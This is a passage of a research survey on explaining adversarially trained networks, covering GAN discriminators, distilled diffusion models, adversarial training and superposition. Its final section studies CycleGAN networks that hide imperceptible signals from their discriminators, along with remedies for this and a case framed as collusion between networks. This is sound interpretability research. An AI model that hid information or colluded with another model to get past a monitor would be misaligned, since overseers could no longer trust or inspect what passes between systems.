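In 2018, Bau and colleagues justified studying only the generator by arguing that it has to represent everything needed to approximate the real data, while the discriminator learns only how real and generated pictures differ. The missing people weaken the first claim, because a generator can evidently do well in training without representing them. There is also evidence against the second.

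Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN on about three million bedroom photographs without any labels for beds. They then analysed the discriminator alone, tracing the strongest responses of features in its last convolutional layer back to the pixels that caused them. A sizeable minority of the features responded to beds, and some responded to windows. A discriminator with random weights showed almost no such structure.

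The features were also useful for other tasks. Radford and colleagues used the features of a discriminator trained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10 photographs with 82.8 percent accuracy. They also tested a simple classifier that used a discriminator's features on photographs of house numbers, with only 1,000 labelled examples. Its error rate was 22.48 percent, compared with 28.87 percent for a network of the same design trained directly on the labels, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

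A discriminator that had learned to detect only its own generator's flaws could hardly have done this. The result is compatible with the proof that adversarial training allows but does not require the discriminator to learn varied features. However, it applies to these discriminators as they were when training stopped. Chen and colleagues later found that class information can rise and then fall, so a different stopping point might have given a different answer.

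A GAN from particle physics shows where studying the discriminator alone becomes difficult. In *Learning Particle Physics by Example* (2017), de Oliveira, Paganini and Nachman trained a GAN on images of jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. Each image is a 25-by-25 pixel grid that records where the energy landed. The "real" images came from an established physics simulator, which the GAN was meant to imitate at much greater speed.

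The discriminator had two outputs. One estimated whether an image was real, and the other whether the jet in the image came from a W boson (a heavy particle) or from ordinary quarks and gluons. The second output is fairly easy to explain without the generator. It was higher for jets with a mass near 80 GeV, the mass of the W boson, and a physicist could have predicted that without knowing the network belonged to a GAN.

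Explaining the first output was harder. The discriminator's first layer has 32 filters, each a five-by-five grid of weights. To see what they respond to, de Oliveira and colleagues applied each filter to the difference between the average simulated image and the average generated one. Because this step uses the generator's output, a different generator would give different pictures.

They also compared the 500 images the discriminator scored as most real with the 500 it scored as most fake. The fake-looking jets were more symmetric and had a brighter central pixel. Simulator images with a bright centre also tended to score as fake, so the brightness was not an error in itself. De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the discriminator rejects such images more readily because they are easier for the generator to produce, which explains one network's scores by referring to the other.

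Yu (2022), in *Towards Explainable Generative Adversarial Networks*, a University of Waterloo thesis, examined why generators omit some objects. Standard explanation methods gave some insight into the discriminator but were "not enough". Yu then analyzed the discriminator further and derived a "Discriminative Score" for each object, and these scores correlated with the objects' distribution. The correlation doesn't show that the discriminator caused the omissions, but Yu did use the discriminator to explain a gap in the generator's output, as proponents of the joint view would recommend.

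### Generators that began as diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it gradually, typically in 20 to 100 steps, which is slow. Adversarial training has returned to speed this up. According to *One-Forcing* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, recent methods use a discriminator to compress a trained diffusion model into a model that needs only one or a few steps.

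Researchers still study the internals of conventional GANs. *Exploring the encoding of linguistic representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, the 2025 study of speech, examined the weights for each input variable in a generator's fully-connected layer and changed parts of that layer's output to see which sounds they affected. But some of the most detailed recent work concerns SDXL Turbo, a fast image model trained using both a discriminator and imitation of a slower model, SDXL.

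In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) analysed SDXL Turbo with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Their dictionary had 5,120 directions, and the best version used 160 at a time. This method avoids a limitation of *GAN Dissection*, which looked for concepts in single units and could identify only classes that its segmentation network had been trained to recognise.

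Surkov and colleagues did not need the discriminator to test whether the features affect the picture. They generated images of a pig and a bunny from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, then inserted the features active in the area of the pig while the model was producing the bunny. The result combined visible traits of both animals. Across nine kinds of edit, these features allowed finer control than single neurons did. One part of the network mostly affected objects and details, and another affected colour and style.

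However, the dictionary learned from SDXL Turbo also worked on the original SDXL without further training. SDXL existed before the discriminator that helped to produce Turbo, so the shared features probably came from ordinary diffusion training. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) trained small add-ons on SDXL that each control one property of a picture, such as a person's age, and attached them unchanged to four faster versions. The controls carried over, but not always with the same strength. The age control changed a standard image-text similarity score by 20.4 percent in SDXL and 19.0 percent in Turbo, while the smile control changed it by 19.7 percent in SDXL and 33.5 percent in Turbo.

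These studies support the view that a finished network can be examined without its training partner. They are weaker evidence that two co-adapted networks can be explained separately, since most of what they found may have formed before the networks were trained against each other.

The faster models had lost variety. Gandikota and Bau estimated, at each step, what the final picture would look like. The fast models settled its overall layout in the first step, while SDXL took about 30 percent of its steps to do so. When SDXL did the first step and a fast model did the rest, the Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 15.52 for the fast model alone to 10.79, below SDXL's 12.74. Gandikota and Bau located the loss of variety, and largely repaired it, by studying only the generators, even though the fast model in this experiment had also trained partly against a discriminator. Whether the discriminator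 contributed to the loss is a separate question, and they treat the loss as a common effect of making diffusion models faster.

The new discriminators are also very different from the one in Radford and colleagues' GAN. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator and a discriminator with about 8 billion parameters each. The discriminator starts as a copy of the pretrained diffusion model. Added blocks collect information from its 16th, 26th and 36th layers and combine it into one score. *SeedVR2* (2025), a system that restores damaged video, uses a similar design.

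A probe of a discriminator built on a pretrained model would probably find plenty of information about objects, but not all of it would come from the adversarial training. The obvious control is to run the same probe on the pretrained model and compare the results. A GAN that starts from random weights has no comparable baseline, because it starts without features worth measuring.

### Where the partner is still needed

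For a trained generator, these methods can identify many features and show which of them put a door or a bunny's ears in a particular picture. They also allow some predictions, for instance that a certain church generator won't draw a large human figure. None of this involves the discriminator. A trained discriminator can only partly be explained by itself, because its features may correspond to beds or particle masses, but its score depends on what one generator tends to get wrong.

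Explaining why a generator has the features it does can require looking at the discriminator, as one result in *GAN Dissection* shows. Bau and colleagues compared two versions of a Progressive GAN, one of which gave the discriminator a measure of how much the pictures in each batch varied. In that version, the number of different objects, parts and materials that matched the generator's units was more than 40 percent higher. Dissecting the two generators reveals this difference but not its cause, which was the extra information given to the discriminator.

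*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes the general relationship mathematically. The idea is to write a trained network's output as its output before training plus the effects of all the updates. For a generator trained in $T$ small steps of size $\eta$, this is approximately

$$G_T(z)\approx G_0(z)-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[K_t(z,z')\,g_t(z')\right].$$

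The term $g_t(z')$ is the gradient of the generator's loss with respect to the picture made from noise $z'$ at step $t$, computed through the discriminator at that step. The term $K_t(z,z')$ measures how much an update for $z'$ also changes the picture made from $z$. The discriminator determines the direction of each correction, and the generator's own structure determines how the correction spreads to other pictures. For example, if a discriminator barely penalises missing people, the generator's structure can spread that omission to pictures made from many noise inputs. The paper's analysis of GANs assumes a discriminator fully optimised at every step, which real ones aren't.

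Recovering the separate terms of the sum would require saving the discriminator at every step, which is impractical for a GAN trained for a million steps. It is much easier for the newer systems, which begin with trained networks and compete only briefly. Lin and colleagues used the version of the image generator reached after just 350 updates. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of their discriminator takes up about 16 gigabytes, so 350 copies would need about 5.6 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. With those copies, researchers could pick a feature that changed during the competition and test whether the saved discriminators explain the change better than the generator's weights alone.

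## The view that an adversary makes a model easier to explain

Training a network against an opponent doesn't always make it harder to explain. Several groups have found that image classifiers trained to withstand attacks have features that people recognise more easily. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) make the claim most directly in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, which proposes adversarial training as a way to make networks interpretable. Most later authors have looked for the reason, and some have found exceptions. In all these studies the opponent is a fixed search procedure.

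### Training on the worst small change

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 method trains a classifier on the worst permitted change to each picture. Its full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(x+\delta,y,\theta)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Dong and colleagues used a variant with three terms. For a picture $x$ and its attacked version $x^*$, their loss is

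$$\alpha L(x,y,\theta)+(1-\alpha)L(x^*,y,\theta)+\beta\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for the activations of the last convolutional layer, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a photograph, say of a bird, and choose a wrong class for it, say "van".
2. Compute how each pixel affects the loss for "van", and move every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers that loss. Do this ten times.
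3. Run the original and the altered picture through the network, both with the correct label "bird", and add up the three terms.
4. Move the network's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

The third term penalises the network whenever the altered picture produces different activations from the original. The min-max objective has no such term, which affects what the experiment can show.

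### Recognisable features, 2017 to 2019

Dong and colleagues first examined ordinary classifiers. They made ten altered versions of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and collected the pictures that activated each unit most. In ordinary photographs, one unit in VGG-16, a standard classifier, seemed to detect bird heads. Among the altered pictures, it responded to many kinds of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds, but not to real birds. Labelling the unit "bird head" from the ordinary photographs alone would have misdescribed what it computes.

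After adversarial training, the units responded to similar things in ordinary and altered pictures. VGG-16's accuracy rose from 0.32 to 45.7 percent on the altered pictures and fell from 68.2 to 62.8 percent on the ordinary ones.

Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also titled *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, counted the units that matched a labelled concept. They used the method for classifiers that *GAN Dissection* later adapted to generators. For VGG-16 they found:

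| Share of units that match | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, in real pictures | 34.6% | 30.9% |
| Objects, in attacked pictures | 6.4% | 17.4% |
| Textures, in real pictures | 11.9% | 18.0% |
| Textures, in attacked pictures | 2.9% | 14.1% |

On real pictures, adversarial training slightly reduced the number of units that matched objects and increased the number that matched textures. The main gain was that more of the labels still applied after an attack. But the extra loss term rewarded this kind of stability, so neither paper shows that training on attacked pictures would have produced it without that term.

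Other groups used the min-max objective without the extra term. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues reported that a robust classifier's input gradients, which show how changing each pixel would alter its output, line up with parts of the picture that are meaningful to people. That same year, Engstrom and colleagues reported that the units of such classifiers correspond to concepts people understand.

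Ilyas and colleagues proposed a reason, also in 2019. They argued that ordinary classifiers rely heavily on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on unaltered pictures but stop predicting it after a small change. Robust features still predict the label after such a change. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1, a feature $f$ is useful when $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is above zero, and robust when

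$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y f(x+\delta)\right]>0.$$

Suppose cats have the label +1 and dogs −1. Ear shape has the value +1 or −1 and matches the label for 90 percent of the animals, so its average product with the label is 0.8. A faint texture in the fur has the value +0.01 for every cat and −0.01 for every dog, so an ordinary classifier can get every animal right from the texture alone. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 can give every cat a dog's texture and every dog a cat's. The texture's average product with the label then drops from 0.01 to −0.01, while ear shape's drops only from 0.8 to 0.78. Adversarial training therefore favours ear shape, which lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 10 percentage points.

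Ilyas and colleagues supported this with an experiment. They altered pictures slightly so that a classifier gave the wrong answer, labelled them with that wrong answer, and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier classified ordinary pictures correctly. The small alterations must therefore contain patterns that predict the classes, even though people can't see them. On this account, an explanation of an ordinary classifier in terms of ears and beaks is incomplete, and adversarial training makes it more complete by stopping the classifier from using the patterns the explanation leaves out.

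### Three features in two dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues' account concerns patterns in the data, and says little about how a network stores them. Superposition may supply that part. Suppose that a layer has two units but the network needs three features, with strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\quad v_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad v_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

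The layer's activations are then $h=a_1v_1+a_2v_2+a_3v_3$. To read a feature, later layers project $h$ onto its direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is the interference from the other features. Here each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5, so the reading of feature 1 is $a_1-0.5a_2-0.5a_3$. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network can recover all three strengths by setting negative readings to zero. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

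An attacker can make features occur together. Suppose the attacker can change each feature by 0.1. If every feature had its own dimension, the reading of feature 1 could fall by at most 0.1. In the crowded layer, the attacker can lower feature 1 by 0.1 and raise the other two by 0.1 each, which lowers the reading by 0.2. Half of that drop comes from the two unrelated features. In a layer with 100 features whose directions overlap by 0.1, changing each of the other 99 by 0.01 can move the reading by 0.099, about ten times as much as changing feature 1 itself by 0.01.

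The overlap also makes explanation harder. The first unit's activation is $a_1-0.5a_2-0.5a_3$. A value of 0.5 could come from feature 1 at half strength, or from features 1 and 2 both at full strength, so no single label fits the unit.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the link between overlap and attacks in small classifiers, where they could set the number of classes and dimensions. When the two numbers were equal, the classes didn't overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks worked, and the changes found by the search closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. Their cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they don't conclude that all vulnerability comes from it.

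The arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. If the network with three features only had to identify the strongest, raising feature 3 would lower the readings of features 1 and 2 equally, so it couldn't make one overtake the other. In an example that Stevinson and colleagues illustrate, with seven classes in two dimensions, the effects don't cancel and the attack works partly through unrelated classes.

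### Does adversarial training reduce the overlap?

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, training them to withstand attacks should reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Each stored feature's vector has a length of about 1, so the sum of the squared weights divided by 20 is roughly the number of features per dimension.

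Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks and varied how often the features occurred. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and attacks did more damage. They then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with attacks that could move an input by up to 10 percent of its length. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the network without adversarial training.

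Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet18 indirectly, because nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 versions that had been trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations from a given number of dictionary directions. They infer that the robust versions have less superposition, and say they have no other hypothesis for the result.

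Another possibility is that robust training concentrates a network's activations in fewer directions, which would make them easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap less. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* found that kind of concentration in a language model. Gorton and Lewis also give layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which belong to a larger network than ResNet18, so it isn't entirely clear which network they measured. The evidence from the small networks is much stronger.

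Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of small network to connect this result with Ilyas and colleagues' account. Of the 100 features in the data, 30 were strong, with values multiplied by 6.0, and 70 were weak, with values multiplied by 0.2. The weak features represented non-robust ones. At all four levels of rarity, the adversarially trained network stored the 30 strong features and dropped the 70 weak ones. The ordinary network dropped none at the two rarest levels. Elimadi therefore argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer to fit into the same space.

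The result is clean partly because of how Elimadi built the data. The attack could move an input by 10 percent of its average length, roughly 0.9 or more in these settings, while no weak feature exceeded 0.2. Because the attack could be several times larger than any weak feature, storing weak features had little value. Features in real pictures don't divide so neatly into two groups. Elimadi also limited the main comparison to levels of rarity at which the adversarially trained network consistently dropped more features than the ordinary one.

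### Networks that gain features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training often increases the number of features in a network. If adversarial training worked by discarding features, the number should fall.

Their measure also starts from a sparse autoencoder. They add up how strongly each dictionary direction activates over many inputs and convert the totals into shares $p_i$ that sum to 1. The number of effective features is

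$$F=\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right),$$

and dividing $F$ by the number of units gives effective features per unit. Four directions with equal shares count as four features. If one has 70 percent of the activation and the others 10 percent each, they count as about 2.6, because the network makes little use of three of them. In small networks with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

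Bereska and colleagues then trained classifiers against a search for small damaging changes, and varied the task and the size of the network. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features on tasks with two classes, at most doubling it, but cut the number by up to 60 percent on tasks with ten classes. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. On handwritten digits, networks with a single layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

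Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that defend against attacks, while a network with too little capacity loses some of its features. Both happened in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and its deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The gain disappeared in a network a quarter as wide.

This might explain why Gorton and Lewis found less superposition in robust versions of a similar network. Their network had to separate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which would leave much less room than the ten classes of CIFAR-10. But one study measured reconstruction error and the other counted features, so the disagreement may come entirely from the measures. Elimadi's small networks, which had only 20 units for 100 features, were certainly short of room.

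The deep layers of Bereska and colleagues' ResNet-18 are the hardest case to reconcile with this view. If robust classifiers are easier to understand because they have fewer overlapping features, those layers should have become harder to understand. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the benefit may occur only in networks with limited capacity, or that adversarial training may replace obscure features with a larger number that people find more natural. Their measure can't distinguish between these possibilities because it counts features without testing whether people can recognise them.

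### Simpler features and smaller circuits

Understanding how a network performs a task requires knowing the circuit that carries it out, as well as the network's features. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a second 2026 paper by Elimadi, compares circuits in two versions of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Both versions were trained further on the same billion tokens of text. For one of them, half of the loss came from attacked inputs, in which a ten-step search had slightly changed the vectors that represent the words.

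The main task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". The robust version activated 1,196 autoencoder features on these sentences, 26 percent fewer than the ordinary version's 1,612. Worse performance does not explain the robust version's simpler circuit, because both versions chose the right name more than 99 percent of the time.

To find the circuits, Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top $k$. All the others received the values they would have had if the names in the sentence were swapped. The faithfulness of the remaining circuit is

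$$F(k)=\frac{Y_{\text{circuit}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{full}}-Y_{\text{swapped}}},$$

where $Y$ is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. If the full model scores 4, the model with all values swapped scores −4, and the circuit scores 2.8, the circuit is 85 percent faithful. The table gives the smallest circuit that reached each level, out of a limited number of sizes that Elimadi tested:

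| Faithfulness | Connections, ordinary version | Connections, robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust version needs a larger circuit than the ordinary version for a rough account of the behaviour, although it uses fewer features. But the ordinary version needs a much larger circuit when the account has to be nearly complete. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85 percent as a real circuit, and by that standard the robust version never does worse. All four robust versions that passed the study's checks showed the same advantage at 90 and 95 percent, as did a pair trained on different text.

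The eightfold difference at 95 percent is less reliable than the fourfold difference at 90 percent. The robust version reaches 97 percent with 2,000 connections, drops to 92 percent with 4,000, and rises to 98 percent with 8,000. If a circuit counts only when all larger ones also stay above 95 percent, the robust version needs 8,000 connections and the other needs 16,000, a twofold difference. The difference at 90 percent is still fourfold under this stricter test. Even the smaller circuit there has 1,000 connections, about 3 percent of the model, which is a lot for a person to follow.

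### A model that represents less

Some of the gain in explainability may come from the model being able to do less. The classifiers in the 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues lost between 5.6 and 12.3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. The robust GPT-2 kept its ability to pick the right name, but its score fell from 0.671 to 0.442 on a second task, completing a range of years with a later year than the first. Gorton and Lewis expect losses of this kind, because superposition lets a network behave like a larger one.

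The result therefore won't help an auditor much if they have to explain an ordinary classifier that is already in use. The auditor could train a robust copy and explain that instead, but the copy may have discarded the features that cause the original's mistakes. The result is more useful to a designer who hasn't yet trained the network and is willing to give up some accuracy.

The gain may also depend on working with images. For a photograph, the designer can restrict the adversary to changes that people wouldn't notice. Training against these changes removes features that depend on details people can't see, so it isn't very surprising that people recognise more of the features that remain. For tables of numbers or text, it is harder to say which changes shouldn't matter. This may be one reason adversarial training sometimes makes models of other kinds of data less interpretable.

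In the GPT-2 study, the search moved word vectors to positions that generally don't correspond to any actual word. The robust model had fewer features, but Elimadi didn't test whether people found them easier to understand. The study also used one small model from 2019, and only one task that both versions performed equally well.

### From a search procedure to a second network

The opponent in these results is a known procedure with no learned features. When the opponent is a second network, someone may have to explain that network too, which could be a new problem even if the first network becomes easier to explain.

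A GAN's discriminator is also a classifier with an opponent, but its training favours different features. In adversarial training against a search for small damaging changes, the altered picture keeps its label, so the classifier learns to ignore small differences. A generated picture counts as fake however closely it resembles a real one, so a discriminator facing a good generator needs features that respond to fine detail. These are often the features that adversarial training would teach a classifier to drop. The astronomers' discriminator, for instance, relied on an edge between black and nearly black sky that people couldn't see.

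The classifier results therefore give no reason to expect a discriminator's features to be recognisable. If anything, they suggest that the features should become less recognisable late in training, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that information about the classes of photographs declined in the second half of a long training run.

The link is even less direct for generators, because nobody attacks a generator's input during ordinary GAN training. A generator could still benefit indirectly, because it learns from gradients that pass through the discriminator, and robust classifiers tend to have gradients that make more sense to people. Researchers could test this by training two GANs that are identical except that one discriminator is also trained to give the same score to a picture and to slightly altered versions of it. They could then dissect both generators and compare how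 many units match objects.

Other learned opponents reward different properties, such as text that a verifier can check or activations from which an adversary can't recover a piece of information. Claims that these opponents make a model easier to explain need separate evidence.

The results should carry over best to a classifier trained against a second network that proposes small changes to each picture, within the same limits as the search. The classifier's objective would be the same, and only the method of finding bad changes would differ. But a learned attacker may never discover some kinds of change, so the classifier could keep features that are not robust to them. Researchers could look for such features by running an ordinary search against the finished classifier, without first explaining the attacker.

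## Does a convincing output show what one network passed to another?

CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains four networks together to translate one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps. The maps look right, but *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) showed that they also contain a faint pattern from which another of the four networks can rebuild the photograph. Nobody had set out to train the networks in steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

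### Two translators and two discriminators

CycleGAN learns from a set of photographs and a set of maps, without needing pairs that show the same place. One translator, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and the other, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Each translator has its own discriminator, as in an ordinary GAN.

The discriminators alone can't make the translation accurate, because a perfect map of the wrong town would satisfy them. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle loss, which is low only if a round trip returns the original picture:

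$$\mathbb{E}_x\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}_y\lVert F(G(y))-y\rVert_1.$$

The usual setting gives this loss ten times the weight of the discriminators' loss. The loss was meant to make $F$ draw the photograph's streets and buildings, since $G$ would need them to rebuild the photograph.

But maps leave things out. Photographs that differ only in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree all correspond to the same map, so an honest map can't tell $G$ which photograph to return. Suppose that half of all roofs have a brightness of 0.2 and half 0.8, and that a map shows every building in the same grey. Any guess between those two values is wrong by 0.3 on average. $F$ can remove this error by drawing dark-roofed buildings at 0.50 and light-roofed ones at 0.51, a difference that people wouldn't notice, as long as $G$ learns to compute

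$$\text{roof}=0.2+60\,(\text{map}-0.50).$$

The error is now zero. But $G$ multiplies every small difference in the map by 60, so an accidental change of 0.01 turns a dark roof into a light one.

### Finding the signal

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, then tested it on new photographs. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. CycleGAN's map was plain grey at that spot, yet the photograph it reconstructed from that map had the dots in the right places. When the researchers increased the map's local contrast, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty. A real map processed the same way didn't have this pattern.

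They then added random noise $z$ to the map before passing it to $G$, and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(x)+z)-G(F(x))\rVert_1.$$

Averaged over 50 photographs, the change came close to its maximum once the noise reached a standard deviation of 3/256, or three brightness levels out of 256, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied over distances of two pixels or more, did very little damage. The visible map consists mostly of smooth areas, so $G$ apparently got most of its information from the fine pattern.

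In another test, the researchers edited a tree onto a grass field, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts, so the two signals had combined almost linearly. But adding one of the changes to a different map didn't always produce a tree, so the pattern isn't a code in which one symbol stands for "tree".

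These tests needed both finished translators, but not the discriminators or checkpoints. Increasing the contrast reveals a pattern in $F$'s maps, but only $G$'s output shows that part of the pattern stands for dots on a roof. The case therefore supports explaining two networks together when one takes the other's output as input, but it doesn't show that a generator must be explained together with its discriminator.

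### Cooperation and opposition

Chu and colleagues also started from an arbitrary map and searched for a small change that would make $G$ produce a chosen photograph. For almost any map, a change too faint to see was enough, and the change needed became smaller as training went on. They conclude that $F$ learns to produce tiny signals while $G$ learns to become more sensitive to them. Overlapping features can also make a network sensitive to small changes, but that wouldn't explain why $F$'s maps contain accurate information about roofs.

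The translators cooperate in that the same cycle loss trains both. The discriminators oppose them, and a discriminator that detected the pattern could have used it to recognise generated maps. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) suggests that detecting the pattern is too hard because the discriminator never sees a real and a generated map of the same place. Faintness alone can't explain why the discriminator missed it, since the astronomers' discriminator had learned to detect an edge that people couldn't see.

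The discriminators may still have favoured a weak signal, because a strong pattern would have made the maps look fake. Chu and colleagues didn't test this by training the translators without discriminators. In neural cryptography, by contrast, the training objective directly rewards two networks for keeping a message from a third.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, describes CycleGAN's behaviour as collusion. It discusses the case alongside PAIRED, a 2020 method in which one network designs tasks for two others, the players, and earns more reward the further the first player outscores the second. In a robotics version, the designer applied stronger forces to the second player. It seemed to tell the two players apart, though the researchers never fully worked out how. As in CycleGAN, the training was adversarial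 but two of the networks, here the designer and the first player, had a shared interest.

The mismatch between photographs and maps may not be the only cause of the hidden signal. Bashkirova and colleagues found signs of one even when translating between two computer-generated actors in identical settings, where each picture has one correct counterpart. CycleGAN scored 6.5 on their measure of sensitivity to noise. The score fell to 1.1 when they trained the network on noisy pictures, which isn't surprising, but it also fell, to 2.4, with a remedy that involved no noise.

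### Attempts to remove the signal

The second remedy was an extra discriminator, which receives an original picture and its reconstruction in random order and must identify the original. Because the two show the same content, small differences should be easier to find. Bashkirova and colleagues tested both remedies on aerial photographs and on street scenes from a video game, which CycleGAN translated into maps that give each kind of object its own colour.

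To measure how much $G$ relied on a hidden signal, they replaced every colour in the generated map with the nearest one that a real map could contain, and recorded how much the reconstruction error grew. The table shows this increase, along with the sensitivity to noise:

| Training method | Added error, street scenes | Added error, aerial photographs | Noise sensitivity, street scenes | Noise sensitivity, aerial photographs |
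|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 446.9 | 251.2 |
| With noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 94.2 | 222.2 |
| With extra discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 212.6 | 235.4 |

Both remedies reduced the reliance on hidden information, but neither removed it. In most of these tests the researchers also gave the cycle loss less weight, which may account for some of the improvement. The test of the noise remedy on aerial photographs kept the original weight, so it best isolates the effect of a remedy. The translations improved only slightly. For street scenes, accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 22.6 percent to about 24 percent with either remedy, while a network trained on matched pairs reached 40.4 percent.

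In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in StarGAN, a face editor that also trains with a cycle loss. When StarGAN added glasses to a face, wrinkles and moles disappeared, but they returned when it removed the glasses. When the researchers asked for a different second edit, the output tended to return to the original face instead.

They tried to disrupt the signal during training by flipping the pictures, changing their colours, or rotating, shifting and resizing them, but the model still found ways to hide information. A flip, for instance, moves the hidden pattern along with the rest of the picture, so it may well leave the message intact. Blurring didn't solve the problem either, and noise helped somewhat but gave poor pictures. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *StegoGAN*, citing earlier work in which blur,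 compression or noise prevented hiding. The results may differ because a network that trains with a disturbance can learn patterns that survive it.

Gao and colleagues' own remedy was to pass fine detail from the input directly to the last part of the generator, which made hiding it less necessary. They also added a discriminator that evaluates only fine detail. They report that the generator no longer encodes hidden information. As numerical evidence, they compared the output after one pass with the output after a second, requesting no edits. The new system scored 0.021, and the versions with altered training pictures scored between 0.059 and 0.122. But RelGAN, an earlier editor whose results they criticise for losing detail, scored 0.024, so a low score is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

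A wrong picture can do more harm when it becomes training data. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn masks, simple drawings of where cell nuclei should be, into artificial microscope images. In one severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, yet the second translator recovered a mask full of nuclei from it. The discriminator had little basis for rejecting the image, because a microscope image with few nuclei still looks real.

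Utz and colleagues removed the upper half of the frequencies from each generated image before passing it to the second translator, but the discriminator still received the unfiltered image. They then trained another network to find nuclei, using the generated images and the recovered masks, and tested it on real images. With the filter, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed nuclei and false detections, rose from 68.6 to 74.0 percent. A denoising network scored about the same, at 74.7, but on a stricter test the filter scored 67.4, the denoising network 62.4, and unmodified CycleGAN 43.3.

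With the filter, the recovered mask closely matched the generated image, but the image still differed from the original mask. This result was good enough for the application, even though filtering only stopped the second translator from recovering nuclei that weren't visible and didn't make the first translator draw all the nuclei it was supposed to.

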